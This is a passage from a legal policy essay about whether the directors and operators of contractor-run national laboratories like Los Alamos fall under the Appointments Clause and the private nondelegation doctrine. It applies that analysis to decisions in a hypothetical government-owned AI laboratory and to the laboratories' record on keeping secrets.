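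Justice Clarence Thomas goes further. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), he argued that a person violates the Constitution by exercising significant federal power without holding an office that Congress has authorised. On his view, the lack of a statute creating the post would make the constitutional problem worse for a laboratory director who had such power. The extent of the director's authority therefore matters even if the post is not "established by Law".

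### The duties that Congress gives the directors

The most important duty is to judge each year whether American nuclear weapons still work. It appears in section 6117 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* moved it there from section 2525 of title 50 in December 2025.

Each year, the head of each national security laboratory (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) must assess the safety, reliability, performance or military effectiveness of the weapon types for which that laboratory is directly responsible. The head must also set up a "red team", which includes experts from the other two laboratories, to challenge the findings.

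By 1 December the head must report to the Secretary of Energy and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates nuclear weapons work between the Energy and Defense departments. The report must state whether resolving any problem requires an underground nuclear test. If so, the head must specify the test and explain why nothing else would resolve the problem.

The Secretaries of Energy and Defense must send the reports to the President by 1 February. They can add comments, but they cannot change the reports. The President must forward everything to Congress by 15 March. If he does not, the laboratory heads must brief the congressional defence committees themselves by the end of the month.

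According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *foundation of stockpile confidence*, the work behind the director's letter takes nearly 14 months and more than 1,000 staff, and the underlying assessment runs to about 100 pages.

Congress also protects directors who give unwelcome advice. Under the U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability*, nobody, including the President's own representatives, may stop a director from presenting professional views on the nuclear stockpile to the President, the National Security Council or Congress, or punish a director for doing so. An earlier version restricted only the President's representatives, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Congress later extended it to everyone. The protection was in section 2538 of title 50, and similar provisions are now in section 6126 of title 10.

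The directors speak to Congress about contested policies. *Lab directors assure Congress that warhead program will work* (Kramer, 2010) reports that the three directors told lawmakers they were comfortable with the Obama administration's policy of reusing old warhead parts wherever possible. Ten of their predecessors had voiced concerns about the policy.

In December 2024 Congress added another duty, which appears in a note to the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters*. If a director concludes that a federal regulation could make it harder for NNSA to maintain the stockpile without explosive nuclear tests, the director must notify Congress within 15 days.

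### Applying the test to Los Alamos

The director's post comes from the contract and from Triad's organisation. Section 6117 assigns duties to the head of the laboratory, but it does not create the post, set its salary or term, or specify who fills it. Congress wrote the section as though each laboratory would already have someone running it. The director's post therefore has a weaker legal basis than the judges' posts in *Lucia*, but a stronger one than the SafeSport directors' posts.

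The law fixed the salary of the clerk in *Hartwell*, but Triad pays the director, and the federal cap limits only how much of that pay the government reimburses. Pay is only weak evidence either way, because many early federal officers drew no salary and lived on fees from the public, as the Office of Legal Counsel points out.

On duration, the director looks much more like an officer. The post at Los Alamos has existed since 1943, through three operators and a succession of directors. Triad's contract ends in 2028, but the laboratory will presumably still need a director. In 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel argued that Congress could not turn the Attorney General into a temporary worker by abolishing and recreating the post every year. A court could apply the same reasoning to a permanent job that the government fills through a series of fixed-term contracts.

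The strongest argument that the director falls outside the clause concerns his authority. He manages Triad's employees as their employer, and Triad deals with its suppliers through subcontracts, as a private company can. His statutory duties do not authorize him to make rules for the public, license anyone, judge a dispute or sue on behalf of the United States. NNSA decides what work the laboratory does and can order it to stop.

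The annual assessment may carry great weight with the President, but it does not bind him. If a director reports that a nuclear test is necessary, the President still decides whether to hold one. The assessment resembles the investigative and informative work that *Buckley* allowed people who are not officers to do, although the commission in *Buckley* was helping Congress, whereas the directors also advise the President. But the Office of Legal Counsel has long maintained that purely advisory positions are not offices.

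A director of a government-owned AI laboratory would probably be in a similar position if the job were to run research, test models and report on their dangers. Congress could even require the reports by law and protect the director's right to make them. But if Congress let the director forbid companies from releasing a model, the director would be enforcing federal law against the public. Paying a contractor to employ the director would not avoid the constitutional problem, because either the Appointments Clause would require a proper appointment or the limits on giving government power to private parties would apply.

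### The case for calling the director an officer

A challenge to Triad's choice of director would start with section 6117, which calls the laboratory heads "officials" and lists them beside a senior military officer, the Commander of United States Strategic Command. The section gives them a permanent duty on a matter of great national importance and prevents two cabinet secretaries from editing what they write. The protection for their professional views adds to their independence. The Office of Legal Counsel itself quotes a 1908 opinion that distinguishes officers from employees by the "greater importance, dignity, and independence" of their positions.

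This argument shows that the directors have influence, but influence does not by itself confer legal authority, and the word "official" in a statute cannot decide a constitutional question. Congress also had a practical reason to protect the directors' advice, because experts who feared losing their jobs might tell the President what he wanted to hear.

*Hartwell* and *Maurice* may help a challenger more. *Hartwell*'s distinction between an office and a contract fits a coal supplier well, but it fits the Los Alamos contract poorly because NNSA can keep changing the duties, much as the clerk's superior could in *Hartwell*.

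The agent in *Maurice* was an officer because he bought supplies and paid out public money for Army construction. Triad also buys supplies and pays out public money, on a far larger scale. The 2007 opinion lists authority over public contracts and public spending among the sovereign powers of government.

There are partial answers to the argument that a laboratory director holds such an office. The agent in *Maurice* held a post that Army regulations had created with Congress's approval, and he acted for the Army directly. Triad's subcontracts pass to the next operator only if a contracting officer directs it, which suggests that Triad, not the United States, is the party to them. NNSA also authorises the work and can refuse to cover improper costs. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that some management of government property involves no sovereign power because any owner does the same.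 A court could reasonably put most of the running of a laboratory in that category, though it might hesitate if NNSA approved everything automatically.

In *Lucia*, Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued for a broader test, under which an officer is any federal civil official "with responsibility for an ongoing statutory duty", even if the duty is not significant. The annual assessment is such a duty, so this test would remove the main reason for not counting the directors as officers.

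Even so, a challenger would have to show that an employee of Triad is a *federal* civil official. Only two justices have supported this definition, and the Office of Legal Counsel rejected it in 2025, reasoning that it ignored the importance of an official's duties and could force the government to change how it hires much of its workforce.

### What a court could do

No court appears to have decided whether a laboratory director is an officer of the United States. The Congressional Research Service cites no such ruling in its 2026 account of continuing positions and the phrase "established by Law". One likely reason is that these disputes tend to reach court when an official has ruled against somebody, as the judges in *Lucia* and *Freytag* did, and few people have grounds to sue over a director's classified report to the President.

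If a court found that the director was an officer, it would not necessarily undo everything he had done. In *Buckley* the Supreme Court left the Federal Election Commission's past acts in force and gave Congress time to fix the problem. Congress could respond by removing the duties that made the director an officer. Or it could let the Secretary of Energy appoint him, because he works under NNSA's supervision and would probably be an inferior officer.

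The operator might still be able to suggest candidates, since the Congressional Research Service thinks outsiders may be able to help with vetting and selection if the proper authority makes the final decision. But the Secretary would choose the director, and the operator would lose one of the most important decisions the contract now leaves to it.

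## When the operating company itself counts as part of the government

The Appointments Clause covers only positions within the federal government, and the director of Los Alamos works for Triad. But if a court decided that Triad was part of the government, the director would hold a federal position. If he also had significant authority, he would need an appointment that met the Clause's requirements.

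This argument would probably fail against Triad but would succeed against some of the other companies the government might use to develop frontier AI.

### The Amtrak test

The main test for whether a company counts as part of the government comes from a free-speech case. Michael Lebron, who made billboard displays about public issues, sued Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, for rejecting one of them because it was political. The First Amendment restricts only the government. Congress had created Amtrak in 1970 to keep passenger trains from disappearing, but the same law said Amtrak would not be a government agency. A trial court ruled for Lebron, and an appeals court ruled for Amtrak.

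In the Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), eight of the nine justices sided with Lebron. They held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government:

- created it by a special law,
- did so to further governmental objectives, and
- keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

Congress can still decide by statute whether such a corporation must follow the procedural rules for federal agencies and whether people can sue it. But Congress cannot remove anyone's constitutional rights by calling the corporation private. The Supreme Court reasoned that the government could otherwise escape its most serious constitutional duties just by setting up a company.

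The word "permanent" matters because the Court used permanence to distinguish Amtrak from Conrail, a freight railroad it had declined to treat as part of the government in 1974. Federal appointees were to hold most of Conrail's board seats, but only to protect the government's position as a lender, and the shareholders would take control once the government-backed debt fell far enough.

In *Lebron*, the Court held that a corporation meeting all three conditions is part of the government, but it did not hold that every other corporation is private.

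### From free speech to appointments

The Court limited *Lebron* to the First Amendment, but by 1996 the Office of Legal Counsel was also applying the test to the Appointments Clause. Two later Supreme Court cases support this broader use.

*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a board that regulates the auditors of public companies. Congress had specified that the board's members were not government officials for statutory purposes, but both sides agreed that the board was part of the government under the Constitution. The Court accepted this, citing *Lebron*, and treated the members as officers of the United States. The Office of Legal Counsel reads the case as confirming that *Lebron* applies to appointments. The case is somewhat weaker support than that, because neither side disputed the board's status.

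In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the two sides disputed whether Amtrak was part of the government. Congress had told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write joint performance standards for passenger trains, which mostly run on track that freight railroads own. If a passenger train was on time less than 80% of the time for two quarters in a row, a federal board could investigate and award damages against a freight railroad that had failed to give Amtrak priority. The freight railroads objected that Congress had given regulatory power to a private company in their own industry. An appeals court agreed, relying on Congress's declaration that Amtrak was not a government agency.

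The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and held that Amtrak had acted as part of the government. Its opinion (available in full on FindLaw) considers who owned and controlled Amtrak and how it operated. The Secretary of Transportation held most of Amtrak's stock and sat on its nine-member board. The President appointed seven of the other directors with the Senate's consent, and the executive branch believed he could dismiss them at will. Congress set Amtrak's goals, required it to keep a route between Louisiana and Florida, and had given it more than $41 billion in subsidies over 43 years.

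A laboratory operator is more likely to count as part of the government under this broader approach than under the three conditions in *Lebron*. The government sets Los Alamos's mission, pays almost all its bills, owns the site and can stop the work, so Triad seems to depend on the government day to day at least as much as Amtrak does. But the government owns no part of Triad and does not appoint its board. Triad's three parent institutions, not Congress, created it as an ordinary company to bid for the contract. The Court began with Amtrak's ownership and board and relied on them again in its conclusion, so a court would probably find that Triad is not part of the government.

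That conclusion is not certain, because the Office of Legal Counsel cautions that the exact wording of the *Lebron* test may not suit every situation. All three cases involved government corporations, and a laboratory operator is not one.

The wording can also cover too much. Congress created a board to oversee Puerto Rico's finances, and the President appoints its members. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that they were not officers of the United States, because their powers and duties were mainly local.

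### How the Supreme Court has viewed laboratory contractors

In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), a dispute about state taxes, the Supreme Court considered whether three contractors at Los Alamos and Sandia were separate from the government. Sandia Corporation, a subsidiary of Western Electric, managed the Sandia laboratory for no fee and owned only $1,000 in government bonds. The Zia Company did maintenance and other support work at Los Alamos, and its subsidiary, Los Alamos Constructors, did building and repairs.

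New Mexico charged a 4% tax on businesses' gross receipts and a matching tax on the use of property bought elsewhere. Zia and its subsidiary had paid the receipts tax on their fees without complaint. The dispute was over the much larger sums that passed through the companies to run the sites. States cannot tax the federal government, and the government argued that taxing this money amounted to taxing the government itself.

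The government had a decent case. The companies paid their bills from special bank accounts holding Treasury money, much as Triad does now. Ownership of the equipment they bought passed directly from the seller to the government. Two years into the lawsuit, the government amended the contracts to describe the companies as its agents for certain purposes.

All nine justices ruled for New Mexico. They held that a contractor shares the government's immunity only if the two "cannot realistically be viewed as separate entities", at least for the activity being taxed. The companies were privately owned, and federal officials did not run their daily operations. The companies ordered supplies in their own names, and Sandia needed advance approval only for purchases above $100,000. The Supreme Court gave little weight to the special bank accounts, which it saw as an efficient way to reimburse a contractor.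 It dismissed the amendments as an obvious attempt to improve the government's chances in the case.

The justices were also unsympathetic because the government had chosen this arrangement. It wanted industry's expertise without putting its contractors under burdensome federal purchasing rules, and it had decided not to use its own employees. The Court had made the same point in an earlier case about an atomic energy plant in Tennessee, saying that the Atomic Energy Commission knew how to have its own staff run the plant if it had wanted to.

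One contractor, DuPont, did win immunity. It ran the hydrogen bomb plant in South Carolina for a fee of one dollar, the same terms as at Hanford, and in 1960 the Court upheld a ruling that the state could not tax it. The trial court had found that DuPont expected no gain and acted as the Commission's "alter ego". The Court later confined that ruling to its unusual facts. Sandia Corporation also took no fee, but it could not rely on the ruling because it and its parent gained technical knowledge and free licences to some inventions.

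### Why a tax case is only indirect evidence

*New Mexico* helps Triad, because the Court found that companies with contracts very like Triad's were separate from the government. But the tax rule has a different purpose from the Appointments Clause. It stops states from making demands on the federal government while leaving them as much power to tax as possible, so the Court required "the clearest constitutional mandate" before it would deny a state its tax. That favours treating contractors as separate in close cases. In *Lebron* the justices worried that the government could use a company to evade the Constitution, so in a close case about appointments the Court might treat the contractor as part of the government.

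Congress can also change the result in a tax case by statute. A federal law once exempted the Atomic Energy Commission's activities from state and local taxes, and the Court read it to cover the Commission's contractors. Congress repealed the exemption in 1953. However, Congress cannot exempt a federal officer from the Appointments Clause.

Finally, the tax test depends on the activity. In 1954 the Court blocked a state sales tax on a contractor's purchases because the contractor bought openly as the government's agent, needed approval for every purchase and was not liable for the price. A company can therefore be separate from the government in general but not when it makes a particular purchase. Deciding who bears a tax also does not settle who may appoint someone with power over the public.

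In a dispute over appointments, the government would also have to stress its contractors' independence, reversing its position in *New Mexico*, where it stressed how closely it controlled them.

### Four designs for an AI laboratory

The government could choose a university or an existing AI company to run a government-owned AI laboratory, create a new corporation for the job, or buy part of a company. The table applies the *Lebron* conditions to each option, treating minority and controlling stakes separately. It omits the public-purpose condition because every option would meet it.

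| Design | Created by a special federal law? | Government permanently appoints most directors? | Part of the federal government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University operator | No | No | Probably not |
| Existing AI company under contract | No | No | Almost certainly not |
| Corporation chartered by Congress, with federally appointed directors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company with a minority federal stake | No | No | Probably not |
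| Company with a controlling federal stake | No | Possibly | Probably, if the control is permanent |

A private university such as Stanford is clearly separate from the government. A public one such as the University of California belongs to a state government, and the Office of Legal Counsel has long held that the Appointments Clause does not ordinarily prevent state officials from helping to carry out federal law. But the Office adds that a federal law must not turn a state job into a mainly federal one. If Congress gave the head of a university-run AI laboratory power to license models, almost all of that person's official power would be federal, so the university's separate status would offer less protection than it appears to.

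**An existing AI company** is the safest choice of operator under *Lebron*, because private founders created it, its own investors control it, and it has other customers. Zia also did private work, using separate staff away from Los Alamos. The Department of Energy usually wants an operator to set up a subsidiary just for the site, but that should not matter if the parent creates the subsidiary under ordinary company law and picks its board. If a law instead created the subsidiary and let the President choose its directors, the subsidiary would be more likely to count as part of the government.

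**A corporation chartered by Congress** would clearly lose the contractor's exemption. Most of its staff would still be ordinary employees, but anyone with a continuing position and significant authority would need a proper appointment. The First Amendment would also apply, so people the laboratory barred from using its models because of their politics could sue on free-speech grounds, as Lebron sued Amtrak. They would not necessarily win. The Court in *Lebron* decided that the First Amendment bound Amtrak, but not whether Amtrak had violated it by rejecting the display.

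Choosing the operating company's chief executive would be difficult. Amtrak's other eight directors chose its president, who also sat on the board. In a separate opinion in *Association of American Railroads*, Justice Samuel Alito doubted that this was constitutional. He reasoned that an Amtrak president who could cast a deciding vote might be a principal officer, whom the U.S. President must appoint with the Senate's consent. Even if Amtrak's president was an inferior officer, the board might not count as the head of a department, in which case it could not appoint him. Alito added that officers must swear an oath and receive a commission.

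No other justice joined his opinion, and the Court left these questions to the lower courts. But Congress could easily avoid the problem when designing an AI corporation. It could keep the chief executive off the board and have the Secretary of Energy appoint him, or it could have the President appoint him with the Senate's consent.

**A company with a federal stake.** The Defense Department has recently bought minority stakes in several private companies, including 15% of MP Materials, which mines rare earths, 10% of Trilogy Metals, and 40% of a smelting venture with Korea Zinc (Press, 2026, *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*). A stake of this size in an AI company would not make the company part of the government unless the stake came with the right to choose most of the board.

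*Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) reports that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, introduced in the summer of 2026, would claim a much larger stake: 50% of every "systemically important" AI company, including chipmakers. The bill aims to pay every American a yearly share of the proceeds. Half the votes would normally let the government block decisions but not choose a majority of the board alone. Whether a company counted as part of the government would therefore depend on the voting rights and board seats that came with the shares.

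If the government bought a permanent majority and used it to choose the directors, the company would still fail one *Lebron* condition, because Congress would not have created it. But it would be strange if the government could avoid the Appointments Clause by buying a company instead of founding one. A court could reasonably rely on the government's actual control, as the Supreme Court did in 2015, and treat the company as part of the government. A temporary majority, perhaps taken to rescue a failing company, would look more like Conrail.

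Press argues that the Defense Department probably lacks legal authority for the stakes it has bought. The White House budget office asked Congress for explicit authority to buy shares, and Congress did not grant it. The department cites the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for expanding military supply, but that law does not mention buying shares. It also generally requires Congress to authorise in advance any spending above $50 million, and each of the department's stakes exceeded that. The Senate has passed a bill that would let one Pentagon office buy shares, with limits on how much it could invest and in which fields.

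Even if an agency had clear authority to take a stake in the operating company, the stake would fit badly with a laboratory contract, because the agency would choose the operator, rate its work and set its fee while owning part of it. Press suggests that competitors could challenge contract awards on the ground that an agency with money in one bidder cannot judge the bids impartially. No court has yet ruled on that argument.

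## Which decisions must stay with federal officials

If Triad is a private company, its director can hold his job without a constitutional appointment, but the private nondelegation doctrine still bars Triad from exercising government power on its own. A separate procurement rule bars agencies from hiring contractors to perform "inherently governmental functions", such as commanding troops. Under these rules, an operator can do most of a laboratory's work but cannot make decisions that bind the public.

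### The coal cases and what followed

The private nondelegation doctrine grew out of two cases about coal. In the 1930s Congress let the largest coal producers and their miners negotiate minimum wages and maximum hours that also bound other producers. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down the law as "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power to private businesses whose interests often conflicted with those of the competitors they would regulate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that the Court found that the law violated the smaller producers' right to due process, so the case was about fairness as well as the separation of powers.

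Congress then rewrote the law so that boards of coal producers could only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld the new law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance". The producers probably still knew far more about coal prices than the commission did, but the prices they proposed were not binding until the commission adopted them.

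The Office of Legal Counsel relies on *Sunshine Anthracite* for its view that a private body can have significant and continuing duties under a federal law, as long as it answers to a federal agency. It also endorses *Kerpen v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (2018), which concerned the body that runs two federally owned airports near Washington. A federal appeals court held that the Appointments Clause has little relevance to a body outside the federal government, and it also rejected the challenge under the private nondelegation doctrine. As at a GOCO laboratory, the federal government owns the site and another body runs it, although Virginia and the District of Columbia, not private investors, set up the airport authority.

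### What counts as real authority

The Supreme Court's latest ruling on the doctrine concerned the payments phone companies must make to a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and rural hospitals. A private nonprofit company estimates how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set what each phone company pays. The advocacy group Consumers' Research argued that the nonprofit, not the FCC, was really setting the charge.

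In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court (2025) ruled for the FCC. The Court found the nonprofit "broadly subordinate" because the FCC appointed its board, approved its budget, gave it binding instructions and would reconsider any decision from scratch if someone complained. The nonprofit could not make policy, and its estimates had no legal effect until the FCC reviewed them.

An operator like Triad would meet most of these conditions, although NNSA does not choose Triad's board.

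Basic questions about the doctrine remain open. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but doubted that the doctrine exists as a separate rule, since nothing in the Constitution's text seems to bar private delegations as such. Emory Law's *SCOTUS Analysis* notes that the Court did not decide whether private delegations face any special rule, because it found no real delegation. The Court described the doctrine as forbidding laws that allow private bodies "to govern". Designing a warhead or training a model does not govern anyone in this sense, so most laboratory work is well within the limit.

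### Whether officials can review a decision afterwards

Lower courts disagree about whether an agency must approve a private body's actions in advance or can correct them later. The dispute concerns the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that Congress authorised in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) overseeing it.

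At first the FTC could reject a rule the Authority proposed only if it was inconsistent with the law or with existing rules. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's judgement. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022. Congress then gave the FTC power to change or cancel the Authority's rules. The Fifth Circuit and the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and Kentucky, agreed that this fixed the constitutional problem with the rulemaking.

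They split over enforcement. The Authority can demand records, search premises, impose fines and sue, all without asking the FTC. Its website listed 3,307 rulings by June 2026. The FTC can eventually review a fine, but the fine takes effect before then unless the FTC or an administrative law judge suspends it.

In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), Judge Duncan held for the Fifth Circuit that the FTC's review comes too late. He compared the scheme to a city that lets car enthusiasts with radar guns pull drivers over and ticket them, and has the police review the fines later. The enthusiasts would still be the ones enforcing the speed limit. A horse owner might also settle before any official looked at the case, and the FTC has no role at all when the Authority sues for an injunction.

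The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same enforcement powers in December 2025, in *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al*. It reasoned that the FTC had the final say, partly because the FTC could make a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission before each enforcement action. Duncan rejected that argument because an agency cannot rewrite a division of labour that Congress has fixed by statute. The Sixth Circuit was also answering a narrow question, because the challengers had attacked the whole law at once and so had to show that it could never operate constitutionally.

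The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. temporarily barred FINRA, the private body that polices stockbrokers, from expelling a firm until the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the expulsion, but let FINRA's own hearing go ahead. *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026) explains that an appeal to the Commission does not automatically suspend a FINRA penalty, so without such an order a penalty can take effect before the Commission reviews it.

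Petitions for Supreme Court review of both horse-racing rulings were pending in September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the federal government wants the Court to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling. Supreme Court Report, a website that tracks the Court's cases, lists another petition, on whether the Appointments Clause applied to the Authority even though it had incorporated as a private nonprofit.

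Until the Supreme Court settles this, the safest design for an AI laboratory is one that would satisfy the Fifth Circuit. The statute itself would require a federal official to approve any decision that binds outsiders before it takes effect.

### The procurement rule

Subpart 7.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation bars agencies from using contracts for inherently governmental functions. The regulation defines these as functions so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform them, and describes this definition as a matter of policy rather than law. Such functions usually involve using discretion in applying government authority or making value judgements for the government. Gathering information and giving advice are not normally considered inherently governmental.

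The regulation's examples include:

- commanding military forces,
- directing intelligence operations,
- deciding agency policy, including the content of regulations,
- approving federal licences and inspections,
- deciding what government property to dispose of, and on what terms.

A second list covers work that is close to what only federal officials may do, such as helping to develop regulations, evaluating another contractor's performance, providing inspection services and interpreting regulations. An agency can hire contractors for this work, but it may become work reserved for officials depending on how the contractor does it or how the agency supervises it. The rules for management and operating contracts also bar an operator from using police or regulatory powers in the government's name, except to guard its site.

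The procurement rule covers decisions that the constitutional doctrine probably does not, such as selling surplus equipment. But it is easier to change, because the executive branch can amend its own regulation.

### How weapons work is divided

In nuclear weapons work, federal officials generally decide what to build and when to use it, while contractors handle design and manufacturing. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of a warhead, Sandia designs most of the rest, and the laboratory directors advise on whether the weapons work. The Defense Department decides what it needs, and the Nuclear Weapons Council approves the main steps in a warhead programme. The Atomic Energy Act allows production only with the President's consent and direction, which he must give at least once a year. Contractors then manufacture what the government has ordered, some of it at Los Alamos. The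 military deploys the finished weapons, and only the President can order their use.

A warhead design has to be built before it can be used, which gives federal officials several chances to step in. But a laboratory's operator could start using a trained model internally the day training finishes, so officials would have to make more decisions in advance.

### A contractor-run laboratory finishes a powerful model

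Suppose a company runs an AI laboratory for the Department of Energy under a contract like Triad's, and its staff train a model that turns out to be very good at breaking into computer networks. No court has ruled on a laboratory like this, but existing rules suggest the following division of decisions between the company and federal officials.

| Decision | What the operator could decide | What a federal official should decide | How firm the legal ground is |
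|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the training run | Method and timing | Purpose and budget | Firm |
| Judging test results | What the tests show | Whether the model is too dangerous | Fairly firm |
| Classifying findings | How to apply existing guidance | What new information to classify | Firm, unless the President changes the order |
| Releasing the model | Only what to recommend | Whether to release it, and on what terms | Moderate |
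| Granting outside access | Routine requests | The criteria, and any appeals | Unsettled |
| Directing military use | Nothing | Everything | Very firm |

The operator could decide how and when to train a model, much as Triad plans its experiments at Los Alamos, because training uses government money and equipment but does not legally bind anyone outside the laboratory. The agency could still reserve that decision for itself in the contract. An order like the one on starting nuclear operations could require an official's approval for any training run above a certain size.

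Testing is advisory work, so the operator's staff could run the tests and report, for example, that a model broke into a well-defended network in 3 of 20 attempts. The government should decide whether that is too dangerous, because that is a value judgement. If a law banned the release of any model above a certain threshold, an official would have to decide whether a model had crossed it, or formally adopt the operator's finding. The operator's staff could also test other companies' models, but only an official should be able to order a company to hand one over.

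**Classifying findings.** Under President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, only the President, the Vice President and authorised federal officials can make the initial decision to classify information. A contractor who thinks a new finding needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The operator's staff can mark later documents according to the agency's guidance. The order covers information produced for the government, so it would cover this laboratory's findings.

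The law does not clearly reserve the decision to release the model's weights for federal officials. The weights would presumably belong to the government, and deciding how to dispose of government property is an inherently governmental function. But publishing a copy is not quite the same as disposing of property, and the national laboratories already publish much research and software. The agency would do better to reserve the decision explicitly in the contract. The law is much clearer that only a federal official could decide whether a private company may release its own model.

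**Granting outside access.** Researchers already apply to use the national laboratories' X-ray sources and supercomputers, and laboratory staff handle the applications. An AI laboratory could do the same for its model, but this becomes difficult if the operator or its parent competes with the applicants. A company that decided which of its rivals could use the government's best model would resemble the coal producers in *Carter Coal*, although nobody has a general right to use a government model. The challengers in the Fifth Circuit's horse-racing case lost their due process claim because they failed to show that the Authority's directors had a financial interest in regulating competitors. Such an interest might be easier to show if an AI company ran the laboratory.

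**Directing military use.** The Office of Legal Counsel treats commanding military force as a sovereign function, and the procurement rule also reserves it for the government. The operator's engineers could install the model and explain its limits, but an official in the chain of command would have to decide whether and how to use it. Congress can give the President wide discretion over military matters. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in *Consumers' Research* that limits on delegation matter less in national security because the President has constitutional powers of his own. His argument concerns power that Congress gives to the President, so it does not support giving a contractor command over military force.

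### Approval in form only

Reserving decisions for federal officials accomplishes little if the operator makes them in practice. This can happen when an official cannot judge a model's test results and signs whatever the operator recommends.

This objection is legally weak. Consumers' Research made the same complaint about the FCC, and the Supreme Court answered that a private party's recommendations need only be unable to take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". The Court also thought that a low rejection rate proves little, because the nonprofit advising the FCC might settle disagreements with it informally beforehand, as former commissioners said it did, or its task might leave little to disagree about. The Office of Legal Counsel similarly distinguishes formal from practical power, accepting that presidential advisers can have "substantial practical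 authority" over policy as long as they have no legal power over an agency.

These explanations fit an AI laboratory less well. The nonprofit added up figures and estimated costs under detailed FCC rules, whereas an AI operator would make hard judgements with few settled rules. A court could treat that difference as important, but it probably would not, because the Supreme Court's wording is broad. Procurement policy is stricter. In a 2011 policy letter, the White House's procurement office told agencies not to let a contractor become so involved that it effectively pre-empts an official's decision, though following that advice is mostly up to the agencies.

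The objection that officials lack expertise is much stronger on practical grounds, although the lack hurts some decisions more than others. An official can decide whether a model that succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts to attack a network should be public without knowing how to carry out the attack, but does need to know whether the operator ran the test properly, or whether a more determined effort would have succeeded 15 times. Judging that takes expertise, which can come from outside the operator. The weapons laboratories already supply experts to challenge one another's annual assessments, and an AI agency could pay a second laboratory to repeat the most important tests. This would take time and money, and the second laboratory might miss the same problems as the first.

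Officials can also write the criteria for release before they see the results, which makes it harder for an operator to argue that a worrying score is acceptable. And they can treat an official's silence as a refusal. Under the FCC's process, by contrast, the published rate stands unless the FCC changes it within 14 days. The Court accepted this because the FCC had already reviewed the figures by then. The FCC can also correct a bad estimate in the next quarter, but nobody can recall a model's weights once the public has copied them, so a release should require an official's signature. The agency would still need enough skilled staff of its own to know what to do when two laboratories disagreed.

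## How well the laboratories have kept secrets

An official's power to block a model's release does little good if a spy can copy the weights first, so the prospect of military-grade security is one of the main attractions of putting frontier AI in a government-owned laboratory. The weapons laboratories and plants have generally guarded their buildings and nuclear material well, with one embarrassing exception, but they have been much worse at guarding information. The worst known losses of information came from people who were allowed inside.

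### Who is responsible for each layer of protection

To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants after checking their background and judging them trustworthy. Their job must also require that particular information, a condition called "need-to-know". The most sensitive work happens on networks with no connection to the internet. Armed guards protect the sites, counterintelligence officers look for spies, and federal inspectors check how well these measures work.

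The contractor that operates a laboratory does most of the work of protecting its secrets, under rules written mostly by the government. Sandia National Laboratories tells newly cleared staff that the policies on classified information come from the federal government and that the laboratory's own policies fill in the details.

| Layer | The government's part | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|
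| Clearances | Investigates people and grants clearances | Decides which jobs need one and applies |
| Need-to-know | Sets the rules | Decides who sees what |
| Classified networks | Sets requirements and approves systems | Runs and monitors the systems |
| Guards and fences | Sets the standard and pays | Usually employs the guards and maintains the equipment |
| Counterintelligence | Runs the programme, while the FBI investigates spying | Employs officers at the laboratory |
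| Inspection | Inspects, and can penalise the operator | Inspects itself and reports incidents |

The Department of Energy's independent inspectors work in its Office of Enterprise Assessments, which runs no laboratory. In fiscal 2025 they issued 21 reports on safeguards and security and 18 on cybersecurity, according to the department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025).

### Two insiders at Los Alamos

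Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and British citizen, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with a team of British scientists and gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. American officials had relied on Britain to vet him, and Britain had cleared him despite his communist past. He confessed in 1950, and a British court sent him to prison. The University of California, which ran the laboratory, had neither hired nor vetted him, so the two governments were responsible for the failure. A laboratory staffed by civil servants would probably have let him in too.

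The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), a panel that advised the White House on intelligence, thought that the United States might never have completed the atomic bomb without the immigrant scientists on the Manhattan Project. But it pointed out that relying on foreign talent increased the risk of hiring people with foreign loyalties.

Responsibility is harder to assign to one party in the case of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist in the Los Alamos division that designs warheads. In 1995 an American intelligence agency obtained a Chinese document that described seven American warheads, including the W-88, one of the most advanced. Investigators looking for the source of the W-88 information came to suspect Lee, but the FBI never found evidence that he was involved in that leak, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). Energy Secretary Bill Richardson fired him in 1999 for security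 violations. Investigators discovered only afterward that he had copied vast amounts of classified weapons data to an unclassified computer and then onto ten tapes, seven of which were missing.

Lee's copying took nearly 40 hours over 70 days, according to the FBI director's *Statement for the Record*. Nobody stopped him, although he had to override controls meant to prevent accidental transfers and removed classification markings from documents.

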